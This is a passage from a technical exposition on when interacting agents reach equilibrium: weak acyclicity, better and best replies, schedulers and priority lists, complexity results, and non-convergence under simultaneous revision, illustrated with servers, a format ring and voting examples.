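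The argument requires each subgame to have only one equilibrium, because otherwise the other agents might reach a different one and never arrive at $e$. *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition* (Yamamori and Takahashi, 2002) shows that with two agents, having at least one equilibrium in every subgame is still enough to make equilibrium reachable, even by best replies. But Milchtaich cites their work for the fact that this condition isn't enough in general, even for better replies. So checking that every restricted version of a system has a stable configuration doesn't, in general, show that the agents can find one.

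Allowing dissatisfied agents to experiment helps in some of these cases. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) studies a looser kind of path, on which an agent playing a best reply keeps its policy but a dissatisfied agent may switch to any other, even a worse one. If a two-agent game has at least one strict equilibrium, these paths can always reach an equilibrium. In the crawler example, a blocked crawler could try the licence at a loss, and the website's agent would then gain by accepting. With more than two agents, the paper constructs a game that has a strict equilibrium in every subgame, but where even these looser paths can't always reach an equilibrium.

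### Policies that are never best

A game is also weakly acyclic for best replies if only equilibria remain after repeatedly removing never-best replies, which are policies that are not a best reply to anything the others could do. The removal is repeated because other policies may become never-best in the smaller game. Milchtaich credits this result to Kukushkin and to Apt and Simon. One example is a contest in which each of three or more players names a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two-thirds of the average share a prize.

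Milchtaich proves the result with a weak potential, the average height of the policies in a profile, where a policy's height is the number of rounds of removal it survives. At any profile that isn't an equilibrium, some agent's policy has the lowest height, $k$. The other agents' policies also survived $k$ rounds. This agent's policy was removed in the next round, so it can't be a best reply to them. The agent's best reply to them survives that round, because those policies were still present. By switching to it, the agent raises the average height.

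Agents that take any better reply, rather than the best one, can undo this progress by returning to a removed policy. Apt and Simon give a three-by-three game in which removing policies leaves a single profile, but better replies can still form a loop. At one point in the loop, an agent gains 1 by returning to a removed policy when it could have gained 2 by switching to another.

### Agents that act in turn

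In a game of perfect information, agents act in sequence and see everything that has happened so far. A policy specifies what an agent would do in every possible situation. Milchtaich credits Kukushkin with the theorem that all finite games of this kind are weakly acyclic for best replies. These games can still contain loops of best replies, for a reason that is relevant to any agent whose developers change many behaviours at once.

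Milchtaich's 2017 paper has a small example, which can be told as a story about a buyer and a seller. The buyer places a small or a large order, and the seller, seeing the order, decides how to serve it. The buyer's payoff comes first:

| | One way to serve it | The other way |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | Slowly: 1, 0 | Promptly: 2, 1 |
| Large order | Carefully: 3, 2 | Hastily: 0, 3 |

The seller starts with the policy of serving small orders promptly and large ones carefully. The buyer switches from small orders to large ones and gets 3 instead of 2. The seller then starts to rush large orders, which raises its payoff from 2 to 3. In the same revision it starts to serve small orders slowly, which doesn't affect its payoff because no small orders are coming in. The buyer now gets 0, so it switches back to small orders, which give it 1 even when served slowly. The seller responds by serving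 small orders promptly again. In the same revision it goes back to serving large orders carefully, which again doesn't affect its payoff. Both agents are back at the start, and each move was a best reply.

If the seller had changed only how it treated large orders, it would still have served small orders promptly, so the buyer would have returned to them and both would have settled there. Kukushkin proved that no loop can occur if agents never change their behaviour in situations that the current profile doesn't reach. The finite improvement property holds without this restriction if each agent decides at only one point in the game. A developer who retrains a model to handle today's traffic better may also change the model's behaviour in untested cases, and so can't count on either condition.

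### Sharing resources that agents value differently

Congestion games in which each agent picks one option and has its own payoff function can loop even under best replies once there are three agents. But Milchtaich proved in 1996 that these games are always weakly acyclic for best replies.

His example of a loop has three agents and three options, which are servers here. Each agent can use only two of them. Agent 1's first choice is server 3 and its second is server 2. Agent 2's are servers 1 and 3, and agent 3's are servers 2 and 1. With his payoffs multiplied by six, an agent's first choice gives it 4 if it has the server alone and −2 if two agents share it. Its second choice gives it 2 alone and −1 shared.

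Agent 1 starts on server 2, and agents 2 and 3 share server 1. Agent 1 moves to its favourite, server 3, which is free. Agent 2 must now share whichever of its two servers it uses, and it moves from server 1 to server 3 because it does better sharing its second choice than sharing its favourite. Agent 3 is now alone on its second choice, and it moves to its favourite, server 2. Agents 1 and 2 are now sharing server 3, and the same pattern repeats with the roles shifted. After six moves, all three agents are back where they started.

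The loop occurs only if the agents move in exactly this order. If agent 2 moves first, it goes to the empty server 3, and each agent is then alone on its second choice, with a payoff of 2. If agent 1 moves first and agent 3 second, agent 3 takes server 2, and each agent then has its favourite server, with a payoff of 4. Both outcomes are equilibria.

To prove that a path always exists, Milchtaich brings the agents into the process one at a time, with the rest held at their current options. Suppose the agents already released have settled and one more is free to move. Its arrival at a new option may push out another agent, which may push out a third, and so on. Each agent moves at most once in this chain, because the option it joins is then as crowded as it will get and the alternatives are as empty as they will get. The newcomer has also left a space at its old option. Someone may move into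 that space, leaving another space behind, and in this second chain each agent moves at most $r-1$ times if there are $r$ options. The two chains take at most $rn$ moves with $n$ agents, so releasing all of them takes at most

$$r\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

moves. For ten agents and five servers this is 275, although the game has almost ten million profiles.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If agents differ only by a fixed amount for each resource, such as a constant extra delay, *Congestion games with player-specific constants* shows that a potential exists and that agents reach equilibrium in any one-at-a-time order. If agents also put different loads on the servers, there may be no equilibrium. In Milchtaich's example, three agents with loads 1, 2 and 3 are arranged in a ring. Each has two useful options and wants to do the opposite of its predecessor, which all three can't do at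 once. If agents choose paths through a network, which use several resources at once, *Complexity of pure Nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* shows that an equilibrium may not exist even with two agents, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

Researchers have also found weakly acyclic games in models of internet routing, where each network chooses a neighbour to forward its traffic and its route depends on the choices of networks further along. Zhao and Chai cite this work as evidence that weak acyclicity occurs in real distributed systems. Some routing models aren't weakly acyclic, because networks can have preferences over routes that no set of choices satisfies.

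### How hard it is to check

Checking weak acyclicity is simple if the improvement graph can be listed in full. One follows the arrows backwards from the equilibria and checks whether this reaches every profile. But the graph grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the work grows with it.

For games with a compact description, such as a list of resources and delay functions, Mirrokni and Skopalik prove that deciding whether a game has a sink equilibrium other than an ordinary one is PSPACE-complete, so there is probably no fast way to do it in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and its complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. The result covers several families of games, including congestion games with unequal loads, congestion games with agent-specific delays where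 agents use several resources, and games in which an agent cares only about how many others choose each action, not which agents do.

The proof builds a game that behaves like a computer. Some agents' policies represent the contents of its memory, others represent the position it is reading, and further agents keep the moves in the right order. Each round of improving moves carries out one step of a program, and the agents reach an equilibrium only if the program halts. Predicting whether they settle is therefore as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program with limited memory will halt.

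The same authors show that deciding whether a given profile belongs to a sink equilibrium is also PSPACE-complete. Under random best replies, profiles outside the sink equilibria eventually stop occurring, while those inside keep a positive chance of occurring. An operator estimating a profile's long-run probability, even roughly, would have to distinguish these two cases, so making the estimate is just as hard as deciding membership.

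These are worst-case results, so conditions that are easy to verify may still exist for particular families of games. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira posed finding such conditions as an open problem, which Zhao and Chai partly answer. They consider collections of profiles in which, for any two, an improvement path leads from one to the other. If every such collection leads to some profile that isn't on a loop within it, the game is weakly acyclic. This condition also applies to infinite sets of policies, such as continuous prices. In a finite game, however, it means that no sink equilibrium contains more than one profile, which is the same as weak acyclicity, so it is no easier to check.

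## Schedulers: rules for who revises next

In a weakly acyclic game, some improvement path leads from every profile to an equilibrium, but agents that revise on their own may never follow one. A scheduler can help by controlling the order of revision. At each step, it picks one agent that can improve, and that agent chooses which better reply to switch to. Simon and Apt (2012) introduced schedulers in *Choosing Products in Social Networks*, for consumers whose choices depend on those of their neighbours. Apt and Simon later classified weakly acyclic games by how much information a scheduler needs to make the agents settle.

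### A contest between the scheduler and the agents

Apt and Simon treat the process as a contest in which a central authority runs the scheduler and wants the agents to reach an equilibrium. The authority names an agent that can improve its payoff, the agent switches to any better reply it likes, and the authority names the next agent. A game respects a scheduler if every path that can arise in this way ends.

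Each step of an improvement path leaves open who moves and which better reply the mover picks. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (Meir, Polukarov and colleagues, 2016) uses this distinction to compare conditions for settling. One of these conditions, order-free acyclicity, comes from Nikolai Kukushkin's work and was not covered in the earlier sections.

| Condition | Who moves | Which better reply |
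|---|---|---|
| Finite improvement property | anyone | any |
| The game respects a scheduler | a suitable rule decides | any |
| Order-free acyclicity | anyone | a suitable rule decides |
| Weak acyclicity | a suitable rule decides | a suitable rule decides |

A game that respects a scheduler is weakly acyclic, because the paths that the scheduler allows all end at equilibria. The converse fails. In this game from Apt and Simon, agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column:

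| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| V | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

At (U, X), only agent 1 can improve, and it moves to V. Agent 2 then moves to Y, and agent 1 moves back to U. At (U, Y), agent 2 gets 0 and has two better replies, X and Z, which both give it 1. If it picks Z, the agents reach an equilibrium, since agent 1 gets 0 from either row. If it picks X, they return to (U, X).

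The remaining profile, (V, Z), leads into the loop, because agent 2's only better reply there is Y. Exactly one agent can therefore improve at each profile other than the equilibrium, so a scheduler has no choice to make. If agent 2 always picks X, the agents never settle. Restricting agents to best replies doesn't help, because X and Z are equally good. Requiring agent 2 to pick Z over X would solve the problem, but a scheduler can't do this because it only controls the order of updates.

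### What a scheduler must know

Apt and Simon distinguish four kinds of scheduler. A general scheduler can use the whole history of profiles. A state-based scheduler uses only the current profile. A set-based scheduler uses only the set of agents that can improve, without using what any agent is playing. A local scheduler is a set-based scheduler that chooses consistently. If it picks an agent from one set, it also picks the same agent from any smaller set containing that agent.

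Local schedulers are exactly the fixed priority lists, which always pick the highest-ranked agent that can improve. The first agent on the list is the one the scheduler picks when everyone can improve. The second is the one it picks when everyone except the first can improve, and so on. If $j$ is the highest-ranked member of a group of agents that can improve, then the group is contained in the set made up of $j$ and everyone below it on the list. The scheduler picks $j$ from that set, so by consistency it also picks $j$ from the group.

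The four kinds differ greatly in how many cases their rules must cover. With $n$ agents and $k$ policies each:

| Kind of scheduler | What the choice depends on | Cases to specify | Ten agents, ten policies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | the whole history | unlimited | unlimited |
| State-based | the current profile | $k^n$ | 10,000,000,000 |
| Set-based | which agents can improve | $2^n$ | 1,024 |
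| Local | a fixed priority list | $n$ | 10 |

Apt and Simon prove that if a game respects some scheduler, it also respects a state-based one, which uses only the current profile to choose who revises next. They construct this scheduler backwards from the equilibria. The construction starts with the set of all equilibria and repeatedly adds every profile at which some agent can improve and all of that agent's better replies lead into the set, until no further profile qualifies.

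If the set eventually contains every profile, the scheduler can select, at each profile, the agent that made it qualify. Every better reply available to that agent leads to a profile that entered the set in an earlier round, so the agents must reach an equilibrium. If some profiles never qualify, then at each of them every agent that can improve has at least one better reply that leads to another profile outside the set. Whichever agent the scheduler selects, that agent can keep the process outside the set. No scheduler can then guarantee an equilibrium, however much history it uses.

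The backward search for weak acyclicity uses a looser test, adding a profile as soon as one better reply leads into the set. At (U, Y) in the game above, agent 2 can pick Z, which leads into the set, or X, which does not. The backward search therefore adds (U, Y), but the scheduler construction leaves it out.

A successful state-based scheduler also limits the number of moves to fewer than $k^n$. If the agents returned to an earlier profile, the scheduler would name the same agents as before, and they could repeat the loop forever. None of the $k^n$ profiles can therefore occur twice. Apt and Simon contrast this with a search through all improvement paths, for which their bound is of order $n^{k^n}$ when no agent ever has more than one better reply. For three agents with two policies each, $k^n$ is 8 and $n^{k^n}$ is 6,561. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of schedulers, since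 a search that recorded visited profiles would not have to explore any of them repeatedly.

### When the scheduler must see the profile

Some games respect a state-based scheduler but no set-based one. Apt and Simon give this example, in which both agents have policies A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| C | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only equilibrium is (C, C). Both agents can improve at (B, B), (A, C), (C, A) and (A, A), so a set-based scheduler must select the same agent at all four. Suppose it selects agent 1. From (B, B), agent 1 moves to C. Agent 2 can then raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by moving to A, although moving to C would raise it to 2. At (C, A), the scheduler selects agent 1 again, and agent 1 moves to B. Agent 2 then moves to B, which returns play to (B, B). Because the game is symmetric, selecting agent 2 at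 all four states allows the same loop with the roles exchanged.

A state-based scheduler can avoid both loops by choosing agent 2 to revise at (C, A) and agent 1 at (A, C). In each case the chosen agent's only better reply is C, which leads to the equilibrium (C, C). The scheduler can choose agent 1 at the other two profiles, and every path then ends.

Both loops depend on an agent accepting a smaller gain than it could have had. If these agents always gave best replies, they would settle under any scheduler. The same is true of every two-agent game that respects a scheduler. Once one of two agents has made a best reply, only the other can still improve, so the order of updates is fixed after the first move. With two agents, a scheduler is therefore useful only if they sometimes make improvements that are not best replies.

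A scheduler that works for best replies can be adapted to agents that make smaller improvements. It selects the same agent repeatedly until that agent reaches a best reply, then moves on to the next. Apt and Simon use this argument to prove that a finite game respects a scheduler for better replies whenever it respects one for best replies. The argument requires a finite number of policies. An agent that could choose any number between 0 and 1, and earned the number it chose, could keep making ever smaller improvements without reaching 1.

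With two agents, set-based and local schedulers are the same, because the only choice is which agent goes first. With three agents they differ. Apt and Simon construct a game with three separate loops, which the agents can leave only if agent 2 goes before agent 1, agent 1 before agent 3, and agent 3 before agent 2. A set-based scheduler can make all three choices, but no priority list can, because they form a cycle.

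Each of the following properties of a game thus implies the next: the finite improvement property, respecting a local scheduler, respecting a set-based scheduler, respecting a state-based scheduler, and weak acyclicity. None of these implications holds in reverse.

### The format ring under different orders

At each mixed profile of the format ring, two agents can improve, and one of them is upstream of the other, meaning that it sends the other messages. At t00, for example, agent 1 is upstream of agent 2, and at tt0 agent 3 is upstream of agent 1. A scheduler that always names the upstream agent settles the ring in one move, while one that always names the downstream agent keeps it looping forever. Both schedulers are set-based, because knowing which two agents can improve is enough to determine which is upstream.

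The ring also settles under every fixed priority list. To keep the loop going, a list would have to rank agent 2 above agent 1, agent 1 above agent 3, and agent 3 above agent 2, which is impossible. Each of these three pairs comes up once in any three consecutive profiles of the loop, so the ring settles within three moves.

Apt and Simon prove that priority lists work for rings of any length and any number of formats. Their proof relies on the fact that the agent at the bottom of the list, which moves only when all the others are satisfied, moves at most once. If this agent uses the default format at that point, everyone else does too, and the ring has settled. If it uses another format and still wants to move, its predecessor must be using the default, so the bottom agent drops its format and has no reason to move again.

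While the bottom agent stays put, the others form a chain that starts with its successor. A move raises the mover's payoff and can lower only the next agent's. If the payoffs are listed in chain order, each move therefore raises the list in dictionary order, where the first entry that differs decides which list is higher. There are only finitely many possible lists, so the moves must end.

Unlike a priority list, a fixed cyclic order gives every agent a turn, and an agent that can't improve passes. With the order 1-2-3, the ring settles within two turns from every starting profile. The first agent to take a turn ends up with its predecessor's format, and the next agent copies it, so all three agree.

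The reverse order, 3-2-1, can go on forever. From t00 with agent 3 first, agent 3 passes because it already matches agent 2. The turns then continue as follows:

| Turn | Change | New profile |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | adopts t | tt0 |
| Agent 1 | drops t | 0t0 |
| Agent 3 | adopts t | 0tt |
| Agent 2 | drops t | 00t |
| Agent 1 | adopts t | t0t |
| Agent 3 | drops t | t00 |

It is now agent 2's turn again, so the agents repeat the six moves. If agent 1 had taken the first turn at t00, it would have dropped t and the ring would have settled at once. The priority list 3, 2, 1 also settles from t00, because after agent 2 adopts t, agent 3 has priority over agent 1 and adopts it too. When the agents take turns in that order instead, agent 3 has already had its turn, so agent 1 moves next and drops t.

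If a coin toss decides which of the two willing agents moves, each move has an even chance of settling the ring, so the expected number of moves is 2. From t00, the ring settles at 000 on the first move with probability 1/2, at ttt on the second with probability 1/4, at 000 on the third with probability 1/8, and so on. The probability of ending at 000 is

$$\frac12 + \frac18 + \frac1{32} + \cdots = \frac23,$$

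and the probability of ending at ttt is 1/3. From tt0 the two probabilities are the other way round.

The order thus affects which equilibrium the agents reach as well as whether they reach one. From t00, a priority list leads to ttt, which all three agents prefer, only if it ranks agent 1 last. Otherwise agent 1 abandons t before both of the others have adopted it. For the same reason, a list must rank agent 2 last to lead to ttt from 0t0, and agent 3 last to lead there from 00t, so no single list leads to ttt from all three starting points.

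A state-based scheduler can reach ttt from every mixed profile by selecting the downstream agent of the willing pair when one agent uses t and the upstream agent when two do. A set-based scheduler can't follow this rule because the same pair can be willing whether one or two agents use t. For example, agents 1 and 2 are the willing pair at both t00 and 0tt, but the rule requires agent 2 to move at t00 and agent 1 to move at 0tt.

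Priority lists also break the loop of three agents and three servers from the previous section. At each step of that loop two agents can improve, and the loop continues only if agent 1 goes ahead of agent 2, agent 2 ahead of agent 3, and agent 3 ahead of agent 1, which no priority list allows. Apt and Simon cite a general theorem by Brokkelkamp and de Vries that congestion games in which each agent picks one option and has its own payoff function respect every priority list if the agents give best replies. The earlier result for these games showed only that some path to equilibrium exists.

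### Restricting the replies instead of the order

The priority rules in the previous section can restrict both who moves and which replies are available. Milchtaich points out that a scheduler based on the current profile is a priority rule that restricts only who moves. Kukushkin studied the opposite case, in which anyone may move but only to certain better replies.

A scheduler and a rule about which better reply an agent picks can't replace each other. In the two-agent game at the start of this section, no scheduler helps, but the agents settle in any order if a rule makes agent 2 prefer Z to X. In the format ring, a willing agent has only one better reply, so a rule about replies has no effect and only the order of updates can prevent the loop.

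Meir and colleagues found a natural rule about how voting agents reply. In one of their examples, two agents and a third voter, who always votes for a, choose among options a, b and c. The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically. Agent 1 prefers a to b and b to c, while agent 2 has the opposite preferences.

Suppose agent 1 votes for b and agent 2 for c, and a wins the three-way tie. Agent 2 switches to b, which then wins with two votes. Agent 1 switches to c, which restores the tie, so a wins again. Agent 2 joins agent 1 on c, so c wins, and agent 1 returns to b. The agents are back where they started, although each move was a best reply.

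Agent 1 gets its favourite, a, elected by splitting the vote for the other options. If it voted for a instead, a would have two votes and agent 2 could not stop it from winning. Meir and colleagues call a vote a direct reply if it goes to the option that wins as a result. They prove that $n$ agents with one vote each, choosing among $m$ options, settle within $m^2n^2$ moves in any order if they use only direct replies. The agents lose nothing by this restriction, because whenever an agent has a better reply, one of its best replies is direct. The guarantee fails if votes have different weights. Three agents with votes of weight 1, 2 and 3 can loop even though each has only one direct reply at every step.

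Kukushkin's ban on changing behaviour in situations that don't arise is a rule of this kind for games in which agents act in sequence, such as that of the buyer and seller. *A semi-potential for finite and infinite sequential games* (2013) calls the moves this ban allows lazy improvements, and extends his result from payoffs to any preferences that don't run in a circle.

Milchtaich gives a slightly different rule, under which agents make only parsimonious revisions. He calls a revision parsimonious if it gives the agent a strictly higher payoff than any partial version of it would. The seller's revision is not parsimonious, because changing only its treatment of large orders would have given the same payoff. Under this rule no loop can occur, whatever order the agents revise in. An agent can always replace a revision that breaks the rule with a parsimonious one without lowering its payoff.

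### Settling faster and at a better equilibrium

Schedulers can be useful even when agents would settle in any order, because some orders are much faster than others. In *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibria*, Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour study this in a game where agents place jobs of different sizes on identical machines. A central controller lets one job move at a time but doesn't choose where it goes.

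If the largest willing job always moves next and makes its best reply, $n$ jobs settle within $n$ moves. No job moves twice, because a smaller job's best reply never gives a satisfied larger job a reason to move. If the smallest willing job always moves next, the process can take exponentially many moves. Both rules follow a fixed priority list, so they need equally little information. Choosing a willing job at random, or the one that has waited longest, takes at most order $n^2$ moves.

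Kawald and Lenzner (2012), in *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation*, found a similar effect among agents that build a network. Each of the $n$ agents is a node that tries to reduce its distance to the farthest other node, and each move replaces one of the agent's links with another. If the network starts as a tree (connected, with no loops), the agents settle within $O(n^3)$ moves, regardless of who moves when. This bound falls to $O(n \log n)$ if the agent with the largest distance always moves next and makes its best move.

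This order is fast because each move roughly halves the moving agent's distance. An agent with the largest distance is always at the end of a branch, and its best move is to connect to the centre of the rest of the tree, which doesn't increase anyone else's distance. Each agent therefore needs only about $\log n$ moves, or about $n \log n$ in total. For 100 agents, $n \log_2 n$ is about 660 and $n^3$ is a million, before constant factors. The true saving may be smaller, since $n^3$ is only an upper limit on how long an arbitrary order takes.

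No scheduler can guarantee settling if the network starts with loops. Kawald and Lenzner construct a network in which exactly one agent can improve at each step, and these agents' best moves return the network to its original form after three steps. Such cases may be rare, since the agents always settled in their simulations of two related games, and the number of moves grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

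In *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics*, Feldman, Snappir and Tamir (2020) compare the cost of the equilibrium a scheduler reaches with that of the best equilibrium reachable from the same starting point. In one of their games, $n$ agents all need a path between the same two points in a network, and the users of each link split its fixed cost equally. A scheduler that always picks the agent whose best reply uses the cheapest path reaches the best reachable equilibrium. Picking the agent that currently pays the most can lead to an equilibrium that costs $n$ times as much.

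Simple rules do less well when agents place jobs on machines. Feldman and colleagues consider rules that compare two jobs only by their sizes, their current machines and the loads on the machines, regardless of which other jobs are waiting. They measure an equilibrium by its highest machine load. With $m$ identical machines, the highest load in the worst equilibrium can be $2m/(m+1)$ times the lowest achievable one, and no rule of this kind can guarantee a smaller ratio between the equilibrium it reaches and the best reachable one. A largest-first rule ensures that the agents settle quickly, but not that the highest load is close to the lowest they could have reached. To do better, an authority would have to look ahead through many possible sequences of moves.

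### Who would run the scheduler?

A scheduler needs the authority to hold back an agent that wants to revise, and independent agents have reasons to refuse. For example, when three agents are all using one of two servers, each wants to switch first, because the first to switch ends up with a shorter wait for service than the other two. A priority list also puts some agents at a lasting disadvantage, since the agent at the bottom can't revise while any other agent still wants to.

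Schedulers, especially state-based ones, may also lack the information they need. A state-based scheduler must know every agent's current policy, which for AI agents could include weights and prompts that their owners keep secret. It must also know enough about payoffs to work out which agent should revise next. Even with complete information, this calculation may be infeasible. *Social Network Games* (Simon and Apt, 2012) proves that deciding whether a game respects any scheduler is co-NP-hard for games in which agents adopt products under their neighbours' influence. No known method for such problems is fast in every case.

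A priority list requires far less information. Its operator can ask the agents in order whether they want to revise and stop at the first that says yes, without learning anyone's policy or payoffs. The operator has to trust the answers, though, because an agent could falsely claim to have an improvement in order to hold up those below it. A fixed cyclic order doesn't require answers, since an agent that can't improve lets its turn pass. But in the format ring, one of the two cyclic orders can loop forever, while every priority list leads to equilibrium.

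In some games, agents settle as long as no dissatisfied agent waits forever to revise. Apt and Simon prove that agents giving best replies settle if the one that has been dissatisfied longest always goes next, provided that repeatedly removing never-best replies leaves only one profile. An agent using a policy that is never a best reply is dissatisfied whatever the others do, so it eventually gets a turn, abandons the policy and never returns to it. The agents are then in effect playing a smaller game, and the same argument applies until only the equilibrium remains.

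A random order requires no knowledge of the game, but a well-chosen scheduler puts a fixed limit on the number of moves and gives some control over which equilibrium the agents reach.

Agents can also take turns without a central authority. In 1974, Edsger Dijkstra described a method for machines in a ring to pass a turn from one to the next. Each machine has a counter with at least as many possible values as there are machines. When the first machine's counter equals the last machine's, the first machine advances its counter by one, returning to zero after the highest value. Every other machine copies its predecessor's counter when the two differ. If all counters start at 0, only the first machine can act. It advances to 1, then the second machine copies it, then the third, and so on around the ring. Once the last machine has copied the 1, the first can act again.

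Dijkstra proved that the ring corrects itself from any starting values. Several machines may be able to act at first, but if they act one at a time, eventually only one can act at any moment, and the turn passes around the ring. Apt and Shoja (2019), in *Self-Stabilization Through the Lens of Game Theory*, describe the ring as a game that rewards the first machine for differing from its predecessor and all the others for matching theirs. The turn never stops circulating because this game has no equilibrium. With more than three machines, these incentives alone don't ensure that only one machine ends up able to act. The first machine must also advance to the next value each time it acts, although any value different from its predecessor's would earn the same reward.

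Agents could run such counters alongside their policies and revise only when they hold the turn. In the format ring, the turn would pass in the same direction as the messages, 1-2-3, the order that always settles. The agents would still have to follow the turns voluntarily, because the counters can't prevent an agent from revising out of turn.

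## When several agents revise at the same time

Taking turns requires each team to wait for the others, which independent teams may not do. Two teams can each test a new policy against the other's current one and deploy it before seeing the other's change. These revisions count as simultaneous even if the deployments are hours apart, because each team chose its policy in response to the other's old one. Agents built on the same base model may also change together when the developer updates that model.

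A schedule specifies which agents revise at each time step, whether one, several, all or none. The scheduled agents all see the same profile, choose their replies to it and switch together, and any that already have a best reply stay as they are. A schedule is fair if every agent is scheduled infinitely often. Computer scientists call a system synchronous if every agent revises at every step, and asynchronous if the schedule can follow any pattern. Some game theorists use "asynchronous" to mean that only one agent revises at a time.

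### The servers and the format ring

Three agents on server A each wait 3. Server B is empty, so an agent that moved there alone would wait 1. If all three revise at once, they all move to B and wait 3 again. Server A is now empty, so at the next step they all move back, and this can continue forever.

This game's exact potential doesn't prevent the loop, because it falls by the mover's saving only if the other agents stay where they are. Each agent expects to save 2, but when they jump together the potential stays at 6. A fair schedule can thus keep agents from settling even in a game where they would settle under every one-at-a-time order.

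In the format ring, simultaneous revision makes every agent copy its predecessor's previous format, so the whole pattern shifts one place along the ring. From t00, agent 1 drops t while agent 2 adopts it, which gives 0t0. The next two steps give 00t and then t00 again. With two users of t, the pattern goes from tt0 to 0tt to t0t and back to tt0. A ring that starts at a mixed profile never settles, although at each step one of the two changes would have settled it if made alone.

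### Two equilibria are enough for a bad schedule

The ring's rotation is an instance of a general theorem that Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2018) prove in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*. Each agent has a reaction function, a fixed rule that gives its next policy for every history of play. The theorem assumes that these rules have bounded recall, which means that a reaction depends only on the last $k$ profiles, for some fixed $k$, and possibly on the date. It also assumes self-independence, which means that an agent's reaction ignores its own past and present policies.

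A limit state is a profile at which play comes to rest under at least one starting history and fair schedule. A system is convergent if play comes to rest under every starting history and fair schedule. By the theorem, a system with two or more limit states is not convergent if every reaction function is self-independent and has bounded recall. Some starting history and fair schedule will keep the agents changing forever.

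Unique best replies satisfy both assumptions, since an agent's best reply depends only on what the others are doing now. Any game with unique best replies and at least two equilibria therefore has a fair schedule under which best replies never settle. The format ring is such a game. The server game is not, because an agent on the crowded server is indifferent between the two and stays where it is, so its reaction depends on its own position. The server game can still fail to settle, as in the example of the jumping agents.

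Jaggard and colleagues apply the theorem to people who each adopt whichever of two technologies most of their friends use. Everyone using the first technology is a stable state, and so is everyone using the second. In every network of friends with at least one link, adoption can therefore fluctuate forever under some schedule. The theorem also implies an earlier result by Sami, Schapira and Zohar that the protocol for routing traffic between the internet's networks may never settle if there are two stable sets of routes.

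### How the proof keeps the outcome open

The proof builds a schedule under which the outcome never becomes certain. A history is committed to a profile if every fair schedule from then on leads to that profile, and uncommitted if there is no such profile. The argument below is for agents that react only to the latest profile and the date. Treating each block of $k$ profiles as one reduces longer recall to this case.

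Suppose two committed histories of equal length have latest profiles that differ only in agent $i$'s policy, and $i$ revises next in both. The other agents' policies are the same in both histories, and by self-independence $i$ ignores its own, so it makes the same choice in each. The two profiles are now identical, and so is everything that follows, so both histories must be committed to the same profile.

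It follows that some starting profile is uncommitted. Any profile can be turned into any other by changing one agent's policy at a time, as in the sequence 000, t00, tt0, ttt in the format ring. If every starting profile were committed, none of these changes would alter the destination, so the system would have only one limit state. In the ring, 000 and ttt are each committed to themselves, so at least one of t00 and tt0 must be uncommitted, and in fact both are.

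The harder step is to show that any chosen agent $i$ can revise while leaving play uncommitted. Suppose this fails, so that from some uncommitted history, play becomes committed as soon as $i$ revises, no matter when it does so or which other agents revise with it.

If $i$ revises now, the possible results depend on which other agents revise too. Adding one agent to the group changes at most one policy, so by the comparison above all these results are committed to the same profile, $b$. Suppose instead that $i$ waits one step while some others revise, and then revises alone. Compare this with a case in which $i$ revises along with those others and then revises again alone. The others have the same policies in both cases, so $i$ ends up with the same policy too. The second case leads to $b$, so the first does too. The same comparison works for any number of steps that $i$ waits. Under a fair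 schedule $i$ must eventually revise, so every fair schedule from the original history leads to $b$. The original history was therefore already committed, which is a contradiction.

The bad schedule is built by going through the agents in order, repeatedly, and each time choosing a way for the next one to revise that leaves play uncommitted. Every agent revises infinitely often, so the schedule is fair. With best replies, agents never leave an equilibrium, so reaching one would make play committed, and the agents therefore never reach one. Jaggard and colleagues need one more argument for reactions that depend on the date, because agents with such reactions can stay at a profile for a while and then leave it.

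The ring rotates in this way. At t00, agent 1 would end the process at 000 if it revised alone. If agent 2 revises at the same time, agent 1 has taken its turn but the outcome is still undecided.

### Limits on how long an agent can wait

The format ring can loop even when agents move one at a time, so the theorem matters more for games in which single moves always settle, such as the ring with shared scores. Each agent there does best with 0 if neither of the others uses t, and with t otherwise. But if agents 1 and 2 revise together at t00, then agents 2 and 3, then agents 3 and 1, the profile goes from t00 to 0t0 to 00t and back to t00. Agents with identical payoffs can therefore still loop when they revise simultaneously.

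Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2011), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, study agents that react in this way, in groups of any size $n$. The loop requires exactly two agents to revise at each step, in a pattern that moves around the group. If every agent revises at least once in any $n-2$ consecutive steps, this pattern is impossible and the agents settle. With three agents, all of them must then revise at every step, so t00 leads to 0tt and then to ttt. More simultaneous revision helps the agents settle in this case, whereas in the original ring it causes the rotation.

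Limiting how long an agent can go without revising can therefore restore the guarantee, but the right limit depends on the game. The 2011 paper constructs systems that always settle if no agent goes more than a certain number of steps, exponential in $n$, without revising. These systems can fail to settle if the limit is one step longer.

### What happens without the two assumptions

Jaggard and colleagues use a small example to show that the theorem requires self-independence. A single agent with two policies always keeps the one it has, so both policies are limit states and the system always converges.

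A penalty for switching also makes an agent's reaction depend on its own policy. An agent gains exactly 1 from every move in the format ring, so if the penalty were greater than 1, no agent would ever move. All eight profiles would then be stable, including the six in which some agent's format doesn't match its predecessor's, so the agents would settle, but often at a profile that is bad for them.

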